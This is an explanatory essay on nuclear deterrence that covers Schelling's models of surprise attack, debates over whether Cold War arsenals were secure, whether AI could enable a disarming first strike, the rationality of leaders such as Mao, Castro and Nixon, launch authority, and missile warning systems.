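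In a simple game, two sides' fear of surprise attack does not grow when the chance of an attack by mistake or out of madness is below 50 percent. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and being caught by surprise −0.5. Suppose each side knows there is a 20 percent chance that the other will attack by mistake or out of madness. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.7, while attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Both sides wait, even if each knows the other is worried. At 80 percent, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch from waiting to attacking comes at 50 percent.

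When both sides protect their forces, waiting remains the better choice even at a higher risk of irrational attack. If a surprise attack succeeds only one time in five, and otherwise leads to the same result as a simultaneous attack, waiting is better until the chance of an irrational attack reaches 90 percent.

Schelling did find that fear can multiply when both sides have warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, and a false alarm may lead to a mistaken attack. As the danger from one side grows, the other makes its own system more sensitive. This increases the risk that it will attack by mistake, so the first side makes its system more sensitive too.

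In a simplified version, suppose each side has a 1 percent chance of attacking by mistake when it feels safe, and adds half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both chances rise from 1 percent to 1.5, then to 1.75, and settle at 2. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10 percent. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising until one side attacks. Schelling's condition for stability was that the two responses, multiplied together, be less than one.

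In April 1958, when Strategic Air Command's commander explained the fail-safe procedure, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviet Union might mistake its bomber flights for an attack and fire first. That month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described American bombers taking off because of a meteorite on a radar screen, Soviet bombers taking off in response, and the two fleets meeting over the Arctic, each side convinced that war had begun. Gromyko was relying on a press report that Wohlstetter called inaccurate, since American bombers had made such flights only as planned exercises, but the sequence Gromyko described was still possible.

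When forces can survive a first strike, one side's alarm is less likely to alarm the other. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has to treat a flock of birds on a radar screen as a possible attack. If it knows that enough missiles will survive, it can wait to see whether anything explodes. Its rival then has less reason to fear a mistake, and can wait too. But bombers that take off to escape destruction may look like the start of an attack, while submarines already at sea and missiles in concrete silos do not have to move when a warning comes. Wohlstetter accepted that greater alertness, dispersal and mobility all added some risk of accidental war.

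Wilson has shown that Schelling built the warning model with techniques he had learned as an economist from models of national income, before he knew much about protecting retaliatory forces. Later in 1958, he and Wohlstetter combined the two ideas and called a secure second strike "stable". Nobody had measured how strongly one country's alert raised the other's, so nobody could tell from the model whether the real system was close to instability. The argument for protecting forces holds either way, because a country that can wait is under less pressure to strike first.

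Less sensitive warning systems would have made both sides safer, but Schelling saw that neither side could check whether the other had kept a promise to adopt them. The promise depended on how long officers would wait before acting, which no inspector could see. Changing the forces themselves was more practical. Schelling compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and argued that if one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

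## Whether arsenals were ever safe from attack

By the 1970s, on the usual view, both countries had forces that could survive a first strike. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained what should follow from this, most fully in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. If neither side can prevent devastating retaliation, neither can win a war, even with a larger arsenal, so superiority is useless and racing for it is a mistake. The essay *Variable MADness* quotes Jervis's list of further consequences: peace between the superpowers, few crises, a status quo that is easy to maintain, and political outcomes that depend little on who has more weapons.

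The claim about the status quo assumes that neither side can win by force. Before nuclear weapons, a state that cared less about a disputed territory could still win it with a stronger army. Without that option, the outcome depends on which side will run the greater risk, usually the one that already holds the territory. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of recent books on the subject, cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that fits this reasoning, finding that nuclear weapons help states deter others but not compel them. In a crisis, though, both sides may believe that they are defending the status quo.

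Neither government acted as if it believed Jervis's argument. In the second half of the Cold War, the United States bought weapons meant to destroy Soviet silos, tried from time to time to defend its population, and prepared to command a long nuclear war (Green, *The Revolution that Failed*, 2020). A decade of arms talks produced little beyond caps at very high numbers. The Soviet Union was also modernising its missiles, while denying that it wanted an advantage. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), American intelligence, influenced by a 1976 panel called Team B, concluded that Moscow meant to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

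Jervis knew all this, but he was criticising American policy more than explaining it, and had called an earlier book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. Theorists who agreed with him blamed the armed services and hawkish politicians for pushing presidents into a senseless arms race. Green objects that they seldom tested this explanation. He thinks the balance was more delicate than they allowed, which made an advantage worth seeking. The disagreement depends on whether either side could have found and destroyed the other's forces. The race itself cannot settle it, since Jervis would say governments were wrong to race.

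### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

In the 1950s Wohlstetter and his RAND colleagues doubted that the United States knew where all the Soviet air bases were. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) shows that it knew much more than they thought. A programme called Wringer questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and produced detailed maps of military sites. Spy planes added photographs, and from 1960 satellites could cover the whole country. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about this work, wrote in 1960 that Soviet bombers took six to eight hours to load and were "just sitting ducks".

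The US Navy listened for the first Soviet missile submarines with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones, although many analysts thought submarines would put an end to this kind of targeting. To get within range of American cities, the submarines had to enter the Atlantic, passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Sound can travel hundreds of miles with little loss in the layer of the ocean where it moves slowest, because sound waves bend towards that layer. The layer exists because sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises.

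SOSUS gave the rough positions of Soviet submarines, and American attack submarines then found them and followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the boats they were trailing. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Lieber and Press, 2017) reports that at times during the Cold War the United States was following every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

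In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class of submarines, whose missiles could reach America from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect them there, and sound did not carry as far in the shallow water. The US Navy tried to detect the Deltas as they left port, towed long strings of microphones closer to the Soviet coast, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how the Navy's strategy in the 1980s explicitly targeted these submarines to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a war. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt "very comfortable" that the Navy could do them serious damage at short notice.

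Mobile missiles were a newer problem. The Soviet Union deployed the truck-mounted SS-25 in 1985, and that July President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons. According to a declassified history, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them. Each SS-25 travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which might use radios. Satellites could trace a signal to an area several kilometres across, which was too large for a single warhead but possibly small enough for a barrage. The missile weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads, and long observation might identify them.

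Long and Green have much better evidence on submarines than on truck-mounted missiles. Censors have blacked out the pages on mobile missiles in the official history, and the stealthy drone meant to follow the convoys never entered service. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but expected critics to object to its frequent reliance on words like "suggestive" and "could have". In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green reply that nobody had studied how Scud units operated beforehand, that the crews used landlines and couriers instead of radios, and that a nuclear strike can be aimed less exactly.

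They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any given time. Even if the United States had met its goal for the SS-25s, at least a quarter of them could have survived. By about 1970, when the Navy could trail Soviet submarines most easily, the Soviet Union had many more missiles in hardened silos and could launch them in a crisis within minutes rather than the hours it had once needed.

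### Accurate warheads and 200 silos

In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, prominent critics of the nuclear revolution thesis, agree that neither side in the Cold War could have disarmed the other from the mid-1960s onward. In the 1950s, they argue, the United States could have destroyed the few Soviet weapons able to reach it. The Soviet Union needed more than a decade of arms racing to build a secure force, according to a Statecraft Lab summary of their later book. They think technology has since made many arsenals vulnerable again.

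Countries have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them, or having too many to destroy. Accuracy defeats hardening. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 Lieber and Press put the chance at about 90 percent. By the silo formula, this is what happens when a warhead of the same power lands about five times closer to its target. They concluded that a plausible strike could now eliminate 200 silos. The table uses their two percentages to calculate how many of the 200 would survive on average, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently:

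| Submarine warheads aimed at each silo | Survivors, 1985 | Survivors, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 |
| 2 | 166 | 2 |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 |

It would have taken 49 warheads of the 1985 kind to match the effect of two 2017 warheads on each silo. According to Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, only about a quarter of land-based missiles would have missed in 1985, so they had less room to improve. The change therefore matters most for submarines, which can fire from close to an enemy's coast. Schelling could once regard them as a threat only to cities.

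Accuracy also makes it more useful to aim a second warhead at each silo, because it nearly eliminates fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion stops the next from reaching the target. If every warhead that arrives destroys its target, a silo survives the first shot only when the missile fails on the way, and then there is no explosion to stop the second warhead.

Lieber and Press also argue that an attacker could now destroy silos without killing millions of people nearby. A nuclear explosion close to the ground lifts soil into the air, which comes down over a wide area as radioactive fallout. A very accurate warhead can destroy a silo with a much smaller explosion, high enough above the ground to cause almost no fallout. A low-fallout strike would remove one reason for a leader to hold back, but only if it worked, because retaliation after a failed strike could still kill millions.

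Sensors have also improved, but it is harder to judge how much this has weakened hiding as a defense. Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network American sensors could watch, but Ludvik points out that they concede in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War. Lieber and Press warn that further cuts would leave fewer targets for conventional missiles and anti-submarine forces, which no nuclear treaty limits. Schelling's calculation about arms cuts also suggested that smaller arsenals are easier to destroy.

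In 2006 Lieber and Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia, using the methods analysts had once used to show that such attacks must fail. They found that the attack could destroy Russia's whole long-range arsenal, but they expected it to fail if Russian forces were already on alert.

### What an attacker would have to believe

In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for doubting the safety of America's own missile submarines. Ludvik similarly objected that because the abilities of modern submarines and the forces that hunt them are secret, Lieber and Press had to argue from Cold War Soviet submarines, which are weak evidence of how easily a modern one could be found. American silos also look fairly safe. In simulations reported in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, 100 to 200 silo-based missiles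 survived even under the most pessimistic assumptions.

Much of the argument survives these objections, because Lieber and Press expect the strongest countries to be able to keep their forces secure. They are mainly concerned with what such a country could do to a weaker one. They also concede that many weaker countries could make their forces much harder to destroy if they had enough time and motivation.

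A strike that succeeds in a model is also far from one that a leader would trust. With two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos, an average of two silos survive, but the chance that none survives is only 13 percent. A third warhead per silo raises that chance to 82 percent, which still leaves the enemy a nearly one-in-five chance of being able to fire back. These figures leave out errors shared across warheads, which could spoil the whole attack. Leitenberg (2026) surveys more than 40 major models of American and Soviet strikes on each other's nuclear forces, but no country has ever tried a disarming strike on another's nuclear arsenal. Ludvik notes that stronger powers have considered one.

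People disagree about how much a small chance of retaliation matters. In the earlier example of the known attacker, who stood to gain 100 and suffer harm of 1,000, the threat stops deterring once the chance that the retaliatory force survives and gets through falls below about 18 percent. If losing even a few cities counts as a harm of 10,000, a 2 percent chance is enough to deter. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that most academics hold something like this latter view. The American government has long preferred "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile even if some get through.

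The calculation changes once a war has begun. A state that is losing a conventional war may threaten to use nuclear weapons to stop the fighting, as NATO planned to do from the mid-1960s, so its enemy can no longer assume that it will be safe if it holds back. Suppose that the weaker state's force has a 2 percent chance of surviving and getting through, and the harm is 10,000. The expected harm from attacking is then 114, just enough to outweigh the gain of 100. If the enemy also sees a 1 percent chance of suffering the same harm by waiting, then waiting has an expected cost of 100, and attacking becomes the better choice. A small arsenal might therefore deter an attack in peacetime and invite one during a war. Lieber and Press think this was true of the Soviet arsenal in the 1950s, according to *Just Like Yesterday?*

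### Whether AI could make a disarming strike possible

Much of the argument now concerns what AI could add to an attacker's sensors and weapons. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that an attacker would have to achieve at once, and argues that a country with a large lead in AI might manage them. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt it. The table sets Pimpale's proposals beside the obstacles they described in their interview with 80,000 Hours:

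| Requirement | How an attacker might meet it (Pimpale) | Obstacles (Winter-Levy and Lalwani) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the victim from launching on warning, before the warheads land | Use AI to find software flaws that confuse or delay warning systems; fire submarine missiles on low paths that cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes | The attacker cannot test malware on the real networks; victims have backup systems and some bunkers 700 metres deep |
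| Destroy missile submarines | Spot wakes with radar satellites; detect hulls down to 200 metres with lasers in clear weather; follow with underwater drones | Oceans are vast and noisy; most drones have little endurance; decoys can play recorded submarine sounds |
| Destroy mobile launchers | Track them with the same radar satellites | Owners can use nets, tunnels and decoy trucks, or attack the satellites |
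| Destroy silos | Use fast, precise missiles | The attacker has to hit submarines and launchers at the same moment |
| Stop surviving missiles | Put tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit | Decoys cost less than interceptors; a nuclear torpedo avoids them altogether |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Use small warheads that kill tens of thousands instead of millions | Leaders may still refuse, as American leaders did when only they had the bomb |

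Wohlstetter's argument about hurdles now applies to the attacker. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of meeting each of the six requirements would have only a 53 percent chance of meeting them all. Missile defence could make up for some other failures, but one missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

Pimpale thinks cost has kept the six requirements out of reach, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by doing most of the work of engineers. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors will go broke first. If the price of an interceptor fell to $100,000, the side building missiles would go broke first instead.

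Pimpale's figures, from two rocket companies, only partly support a tenfold fall in costs. Research and development take 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration takes 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production, which includes welding, materials and launch operations. Pimpale expects some savings there because production also involves engineers. Components could become cheaper too. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for more than $100,000, although its parts cost a few thousand.

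Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the threatened country to respond. Satellite fleets and underwater sensor networks take years to build, and that country would notice the work. Many countermeasures are also cheap, and some, such as hanging nets over roads or driving launchers faster, do not require advanced AI. They cite the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years. AI might even help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

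They are less sure about what would happen if AI improved very suddenly. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. An AI system that could interpret them all might find mobile launchers without any new satellites. The launchers' owner might not notice the change, and would then have no reason to start on countermeasures.

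Even a country that knew about the danger might be slow to respond. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They doubt the United States could repair its present forces as fast as AI might find weaknesses in them. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, so that one discovery could not defeat them all, but admit this could start an arms race.

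A country that fears a disarming strike may take dangerous steps long before anyone can carry one out. Pimpale expects such countries to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider more extreme steps, such as letting more people order a launch or rigging the arsenal to fire automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. Either step would increase the risk of accidental war, as Eisenhower's delegation of authority did.

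## Leaders who wanted to survive

An arsenal that is safe from attack deters only leaders who want to avoid being hit by it. Strategists usually assumed that leaders wanted this when they called them "rational", a word that combines three claims. The first is that leaders have consistent aims, so that one who prefers peace to a limited war, and a limited war to ruin, also prefers peace to ruin. The second is that they choose means that fit their aims, which requires some idea of how the other side will respond. The third is that they value their own survival and their country's.

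A person can be consistent and have good judgement without wanting to live. A leader who thinks destroying an enemy is worth his own country's destruction may reason perfectly well, and so may a member of a small group who is willing to die for its cause. Threatening such people with death does not deter them, because they have already accepted dying.

The formula for deterrence shows how much depends on the wish to survive. Suppose that attacking again brings a gain of 100, and that the true chance of suffering retaliation is 28.5 percent, as it was for the known attacker:

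| Leader | Chance of retaliation, in the leader's eyes | Harm, as the leader values it | Expected harm | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges well and wants to survive | 28.5% | 10,000 | 2,850 | Yes |
| Judges badly and wants to survive | 3.6% | 10,000 | 356 | Yes |
| Judges well and cares little about survival | 28.5% | 200 | 57 | No |

The leader with bad judgement still does not attack, even though he underestimates by half each of the chances that the victim's forces will survive, that the victim will identify the attacker and that the victim will fire back.

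Inconsistent aims may do little harm to deterrence. During the missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy's advisers kept changing their minds about whether to bomb, invade or blockade Cuba. A committee's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. But if every member ranks nuclear war last, the inconsistency is only about the other options.

### Sensitive to costs

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the least demanding version of the assumption in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), which was that rulers are "sensitive to costs." He took it from Shai Feldman, who had argued that Arab leaders, like other rulers, avoided extreme risks for this reason and needed no intricate calculation to do so. As Waltz wrote, "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule." In a conventional war, leaders have to guess who will win, and they often guess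 wrong. With nuclear weapons, they only have to ask whether they might lose one city or ten, and that prospect can deter a ruler who is neither clever nor entirely sane.

Waltz tested the claim on rulers whom Westerners commonly called irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda, who slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed British troops might come. Muammar Qaddafi of Libya exchanged air raids with Egypt in 1977, then let other Arab leaders mediate. *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, adds a later example from Waltz, in which Saddam Hussein chose not to fire lethal warheads at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War. But Saddam did fire missiles with conventional warheads, and he had refused to leave Kuwait when a much stronger coalition told him to, so he was sensitive to costs but not good at foreseeing them.

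Waltz thought that a nuclear threat would almost surely have stopped Adolf Hitler in 1939, when Hitler was calculating realistically and did not expect Britain and France to fight for Poland. But Waltz admitted that in 1945 Hitler might have fired nuclear weapons at the advancing Allies whatever happened to Germany. By then Hitler had much less to lose, and a ruler in that position can become impossible to deter even if his character hasn't changed. If defeat is about to take 9,900 of the 10,000 he has at stake, retaliation can take only the last 100. A 28.5 percent chance of losing that 100 is an expected harm of 28.5, which is too little to deter him.

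Waltz gave two answers. The first was that a ruler facing certain defeat may lose his authority. Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945, and nobody carried out the order. The second was that other countries would take care never to push a nuclear state that far. This answer is stronger, but it depends on the winning side's restraint. Restraint was good policy for the United States and the Soviet Union, which mostly followed it, but it gives no protection against a regime that is collapsing for internal reasons.

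### Leaders who misjudge a threat

Jervis and fellow political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein doubted that leaders judge threats well enough for deterrence to be reliable. In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), they distinguished two sources of error. The first is ordinary habits of mind, such as seeing what one expects to see and assuming that one's own peaceful intentions are obvious to everyone. The second is motivated bias, in which a leader who cannot bear the present situation, or who will fall from power if nothing changes, comes to believe that a risky policy will work because he needs it to.

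Lebow's example was Argentina's military government, which faced unrest at home in 1982 and persuaded itself that Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands. Stein studied Egypt, which attacked Israeli forces in 1973 although Israel had the stronger army and probably had nuclear weapons. If leaders can ignore such plain signs, making a threat clearer may not deter them. In the table, the leader who wants to survive will attack only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below 1 percent, but wishful thinking can lower his estimate that far.

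However, both attacks were on distant or occupied territory, and neither attacker was risking its existence. Waltz had noted that Israel's weapons could hardly protect land it had occupied, since nobody expected it to commit national suicide to keep that land. The cases are good evidence that leaders misjudge whether an opponent will fight, but weaker evidence that they overlook the danger of annihilation.

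The Cuban missile crisis comes closer to a real test. In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), Lebow and Stein argued that American missiles and boasts of superiority helped drive Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba, and that he then talked himself into believing he could install them secretly. On this account, American threats provoked the kind of move they were supposed to prevent. Despite his earlier bad judgement, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles six days after Kennedy announced their discovery, and fear of nuclear war did much to persuade him. That fear could influence him only because the two leaders had six days in which nothing went irreparably wrong.

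Leaders can also misread each other without being biased, because they use the same word to mean different things. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, describes "strategic deterrence" in Russian doctrine as a continuous effort to influence an adversary, in peace and in war, by military and other means. A Russian official may sincerely call something deterrence that a Western official sees as coercion.

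### The case against retaliating

Leaders who want to survive are easier to deter, but their own threats to retaliate are less believable. Once deterrence has failed, firing back saves nobody and may bring another attack. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (2022) sets out the argument that a rational person could not even intend to retaliate, because doing so would inflict enormous harm for no useful purpose.

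Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour, who study conflict with game theory, think this difficulty ruins the classical theory of deterrence. Classical theorists often used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side ranks winning first, the status quo second, giving in third and a collision last. Zagare points out in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that the status quo is not an equilibrium of this game, because a state that expects its rival to stay peaceful does better by challenging it. Only the fear that the rival will fight back could prevent the challenge, but the rival also ranks a collision last and would do better to give in. Zagare concludes that, to explain why the superpowers never fought, the theory has to treat leaders as rational when someone is deterring them and irrational when they are deterring someone else.

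Waltz recognized this problem but thought it was the wrong one to worry about. An attacker would lose everything if the victim retaliated, so the mere possibility of retaliation deters it, and no state can rely heavily on another being rational. In NSI's *Tri-polar Deterrence*, Zagare objects to a similar idea, which he attributes to Schelling, that seeming less than fully rational can be an advantage. He argues that a theory that lets its players be irrational when convenient can support any policy and its opposite.

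Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, therefore built a theory in which every player chooses rationally at every step, including steps that the game never reaches. In one of its games, a challenger first decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender concedes or resists, and if the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights. The solution comes from working backwards from that last choice. Zagare gives three versions:

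| Challenger's ranking, best to worst | If the choice is to concede or fight, the defender would | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defender concedes, war, status quo, backing down | Fight | War |
| Defender concedes, status quo, backing down, war | Concede | Status quo |
| Defender concedes, status quo, war, backing down | Concede | Defender concedes |

In the version that ends in war, the challenger prefers war to the status quo, so it makes its demand even though it knows the defender will resist, and then it fights. The defender's threat is sincere but doesn't deter the challenger. Zagare proves that deterrence always fails against such a challenger, which is the formal reason for assuming that leaders want to survive. In the version where the status quo holds, neither side is willing to fight, but the defender can safely resist because it knows the challenger would back down.

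A wish to survive is not enough by itself to deter a leader. In the last version, the challenger would rather keep the peace than fight, but it would also rather fight than be humiliated, and it challenges because it knows that the defender will concede. Real leaders are never that sure, and a small chance of having misread the defender may be enough to stop them. Zagare and Kilgour are right that the classical theory does not follow from its own assumptions, but Waltz's claim about how frightened leaders behave does not depend on whether it does.

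### Mao and half of mankind

In November 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of mankind, but that the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. He said the population would return to 2.7 billion in a number of years. If he meant this literally, he valued victory above the lives of hundreds of millions of his own people.

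China had no nuclear weapons at the time, and a leader who cannot answer a nuclear threat has good reason to say that it does not frighten him, whether or not that is true. Mao acted far more carefully than he spoke. When China shelled the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy in 1958, he ordered his gunners not to fire at the American warships escorting supplies, according to later Chinese accounts. On the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In October 1969, after border fighting with the Soviet Union, China's leaders scattered from Beijing because they feared a Soviet attack.

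This fits Waltz's observation that states with radical politics at home seldom stay radical abroad. But we cannot tell from this what Mao would have done with a large arsenal if his government had been about to fall. His talk was also risky, because both superpowers considered destroying China's nuclear programme in its early years.

### Castro's letter

Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev on 26 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis. Unlike Mao's speech, the letter was private, and Castro wrote it expecting an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He thought air strikes were more likely than an invasion. But he wrote that if the Americans did invade to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. An invasion would be "the moment to eliminate this danger forever", in the JFK Library's translation, however harsh and terrible the solution.

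Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a Soviet first strike. On 28 October he agreed to withdraw the missiles, and he later counted Castro's warning among the consultations before that decision. His reply to Castro of 30 October is in the letters between Castro and Khrushchev (1962), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*. In it he called the idea wrong and warned that Cuba would have been the first to burn. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote. Castro protested the next day that he had meant a response to an invasion, not an unprovoked attack. The Militant reports that he told NBC thirty years later that Cuba had not wanted war but "an honorable solution". According to McNamara, Castro also said in 1992 that he had known Cuba would be destroyed.

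Castro's aims were consistent and he understood the consequences. He wanted his country to survive, but not above everything else, and an invasion would have taken away most of what he hoped to save. Threatening Cuba with destruction might not have deterred him at that point. The threat did not need to deter him, because the nuclear weapons on the island were under Soviet command and Khrushchev still had a country to lose. If Castro had controlled them, the Americans would have been relying on him to put survival first, an assumption his letter contradicts.

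### Nixon's alert

President Richard Nixon hoped to gain by appearing not to care about the consequences. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told a Pentagon official in 1972 that the strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'", according to Burr and Kimball (2015). They argue that a secret worldwide alert from 13 to 30 October 1969 applied this strategy and was meant to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make concessions. Bombers went on higher alert, more missile submarines put to sea, and destroyers shadowed Soviet merchant ships. In the last four days, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew circuits over eastern Alaska.

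The operation was carefully planned, though it was meant to look mad. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball 2002) shows that the Pentagon chose steps that Soviet intelligence would notice without being alarmed, and ruled out extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet borders for fear of an incident. Commanders around the world carried out the orders without knowing why. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained afterwards that he could not measure the operation's success because its objectives were "unknown".

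The reasons for the 1969 alert are still in dispute. State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. The alert may instead have been a warning to Moscow not to attack China, whose leaders were then leaving Beijing. Either way, it had little detectable effect. The Soviet navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, but the CIA saw no acute concern in Moscow, and Burr and Kimball found no effect on Soviet policy towards Vietnam or on North Vietnam's position in the peace talks.

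Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge the alert dangerous as well as ineffective. One danger came from an annual exercise, due at the same time, in which commanders would send mock orders to use nuclear weapons. Defense Intelligence Agency officials warned that Soviet listeners might connect those messages with the real alert, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird cut back the exercise.

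The plan attributed to Nixon assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to survive, because a threat to their lives would not have frightened them otherwise. Nixon wanted to survive too, so he sent a signal too weak to make anyone think he was mad. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether an alarming bluff would have worked.

### Who could give the order

Waltz relied on subordinates as well as on the sanity of rulers. "One man alone does not make war," he wrote, and he doubted that many generals would obey a madman. The 1969 alert partly supports him. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes officials who fought presidential orders, ignored them or carried them out only in part. But it also describes commanders who carried out other orders more vigorously than they had to, because it suited their own organisations. Sagan bases a wider critique of deterrence on such behaviour.

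In the Soviet Union, Khrushchev had to keep the support of other party leaders, who criticized him over the Cuban missile crisis when they removed him in October 1964. In the United States, most of the safeguards kept subordinates from starting a war against the president's wishes but did not stop a president from starting one. Two officers had to act together to launch a missile, and from the 1960s coded locks kept crews from using many weapons without permission.

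On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. The rule was meant to restrain the military, but once missiles had cut the warning time to half an hour or less, it also allowed a fast response. A president did not have to consult advisers, and no official had a veto. Officers could refuse an illegal order, but they would have had only minutes to decide whether it was illegal. A week after taking office, Nixon was briefed on the choice he would face if warning of an attack arrived. Kissinger later said of Nixon's reaction, "It didn't fill him with enthusiasm," according to Hoffman's *Four Minutes to Armageddon*.

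In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to command a missile crew, asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The following summer, as the Watergate scandal was ending Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal power to do this, and his instruction was never tested.

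The American president still decides alone whether to launch nuclear weapons, as does the French president. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces and calls for an automatic strike if an enemy attacks the command system. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase for sending launch orders, and outside experts disagree about whether the president needs the other two to order a launch.

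Supporters of the American rule argue that retaliation might come too late, or not at all, if a president had to persuade anyone else. That argument is much weaker for a first strike, which a president could usually take time to discuss. Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a law that would forbid a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, but Congress has not passed it.

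## Missile warning and knowing who attacked

A president would have had minutes to decide whether to retaliate, relying on satellites and radars to detect missiles and on officers to judge whether the attack was real and who had launched it. Good warning helps deterrence by giving bombers and commanders time to escape, which raises s in the formula, and by identifying the attacker, which raises a. But a false warning can start a nuclear war.

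### From ignition to decision

In the early 1960s, American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. In the 1970s, satellites that detected the heat of missile exhaust raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, satellites would detect attacking missiles shortly after launch. Radars near the American coasts would pick up any submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and radars further north would pick up land-based missiles several minutes later.

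All the data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. These posts also received some data directly from the satellites and coastal radars, so their officers could compare it with NORAD's analysis.

When a signal looked suspicious, the four posts conferred by telephone. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They moved up to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only four times. One of those conferences followed the real launch of four Soviet submarine missiles in a training exercise. The last step was a conference with the president,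 and by October 1980 nobody had called one.

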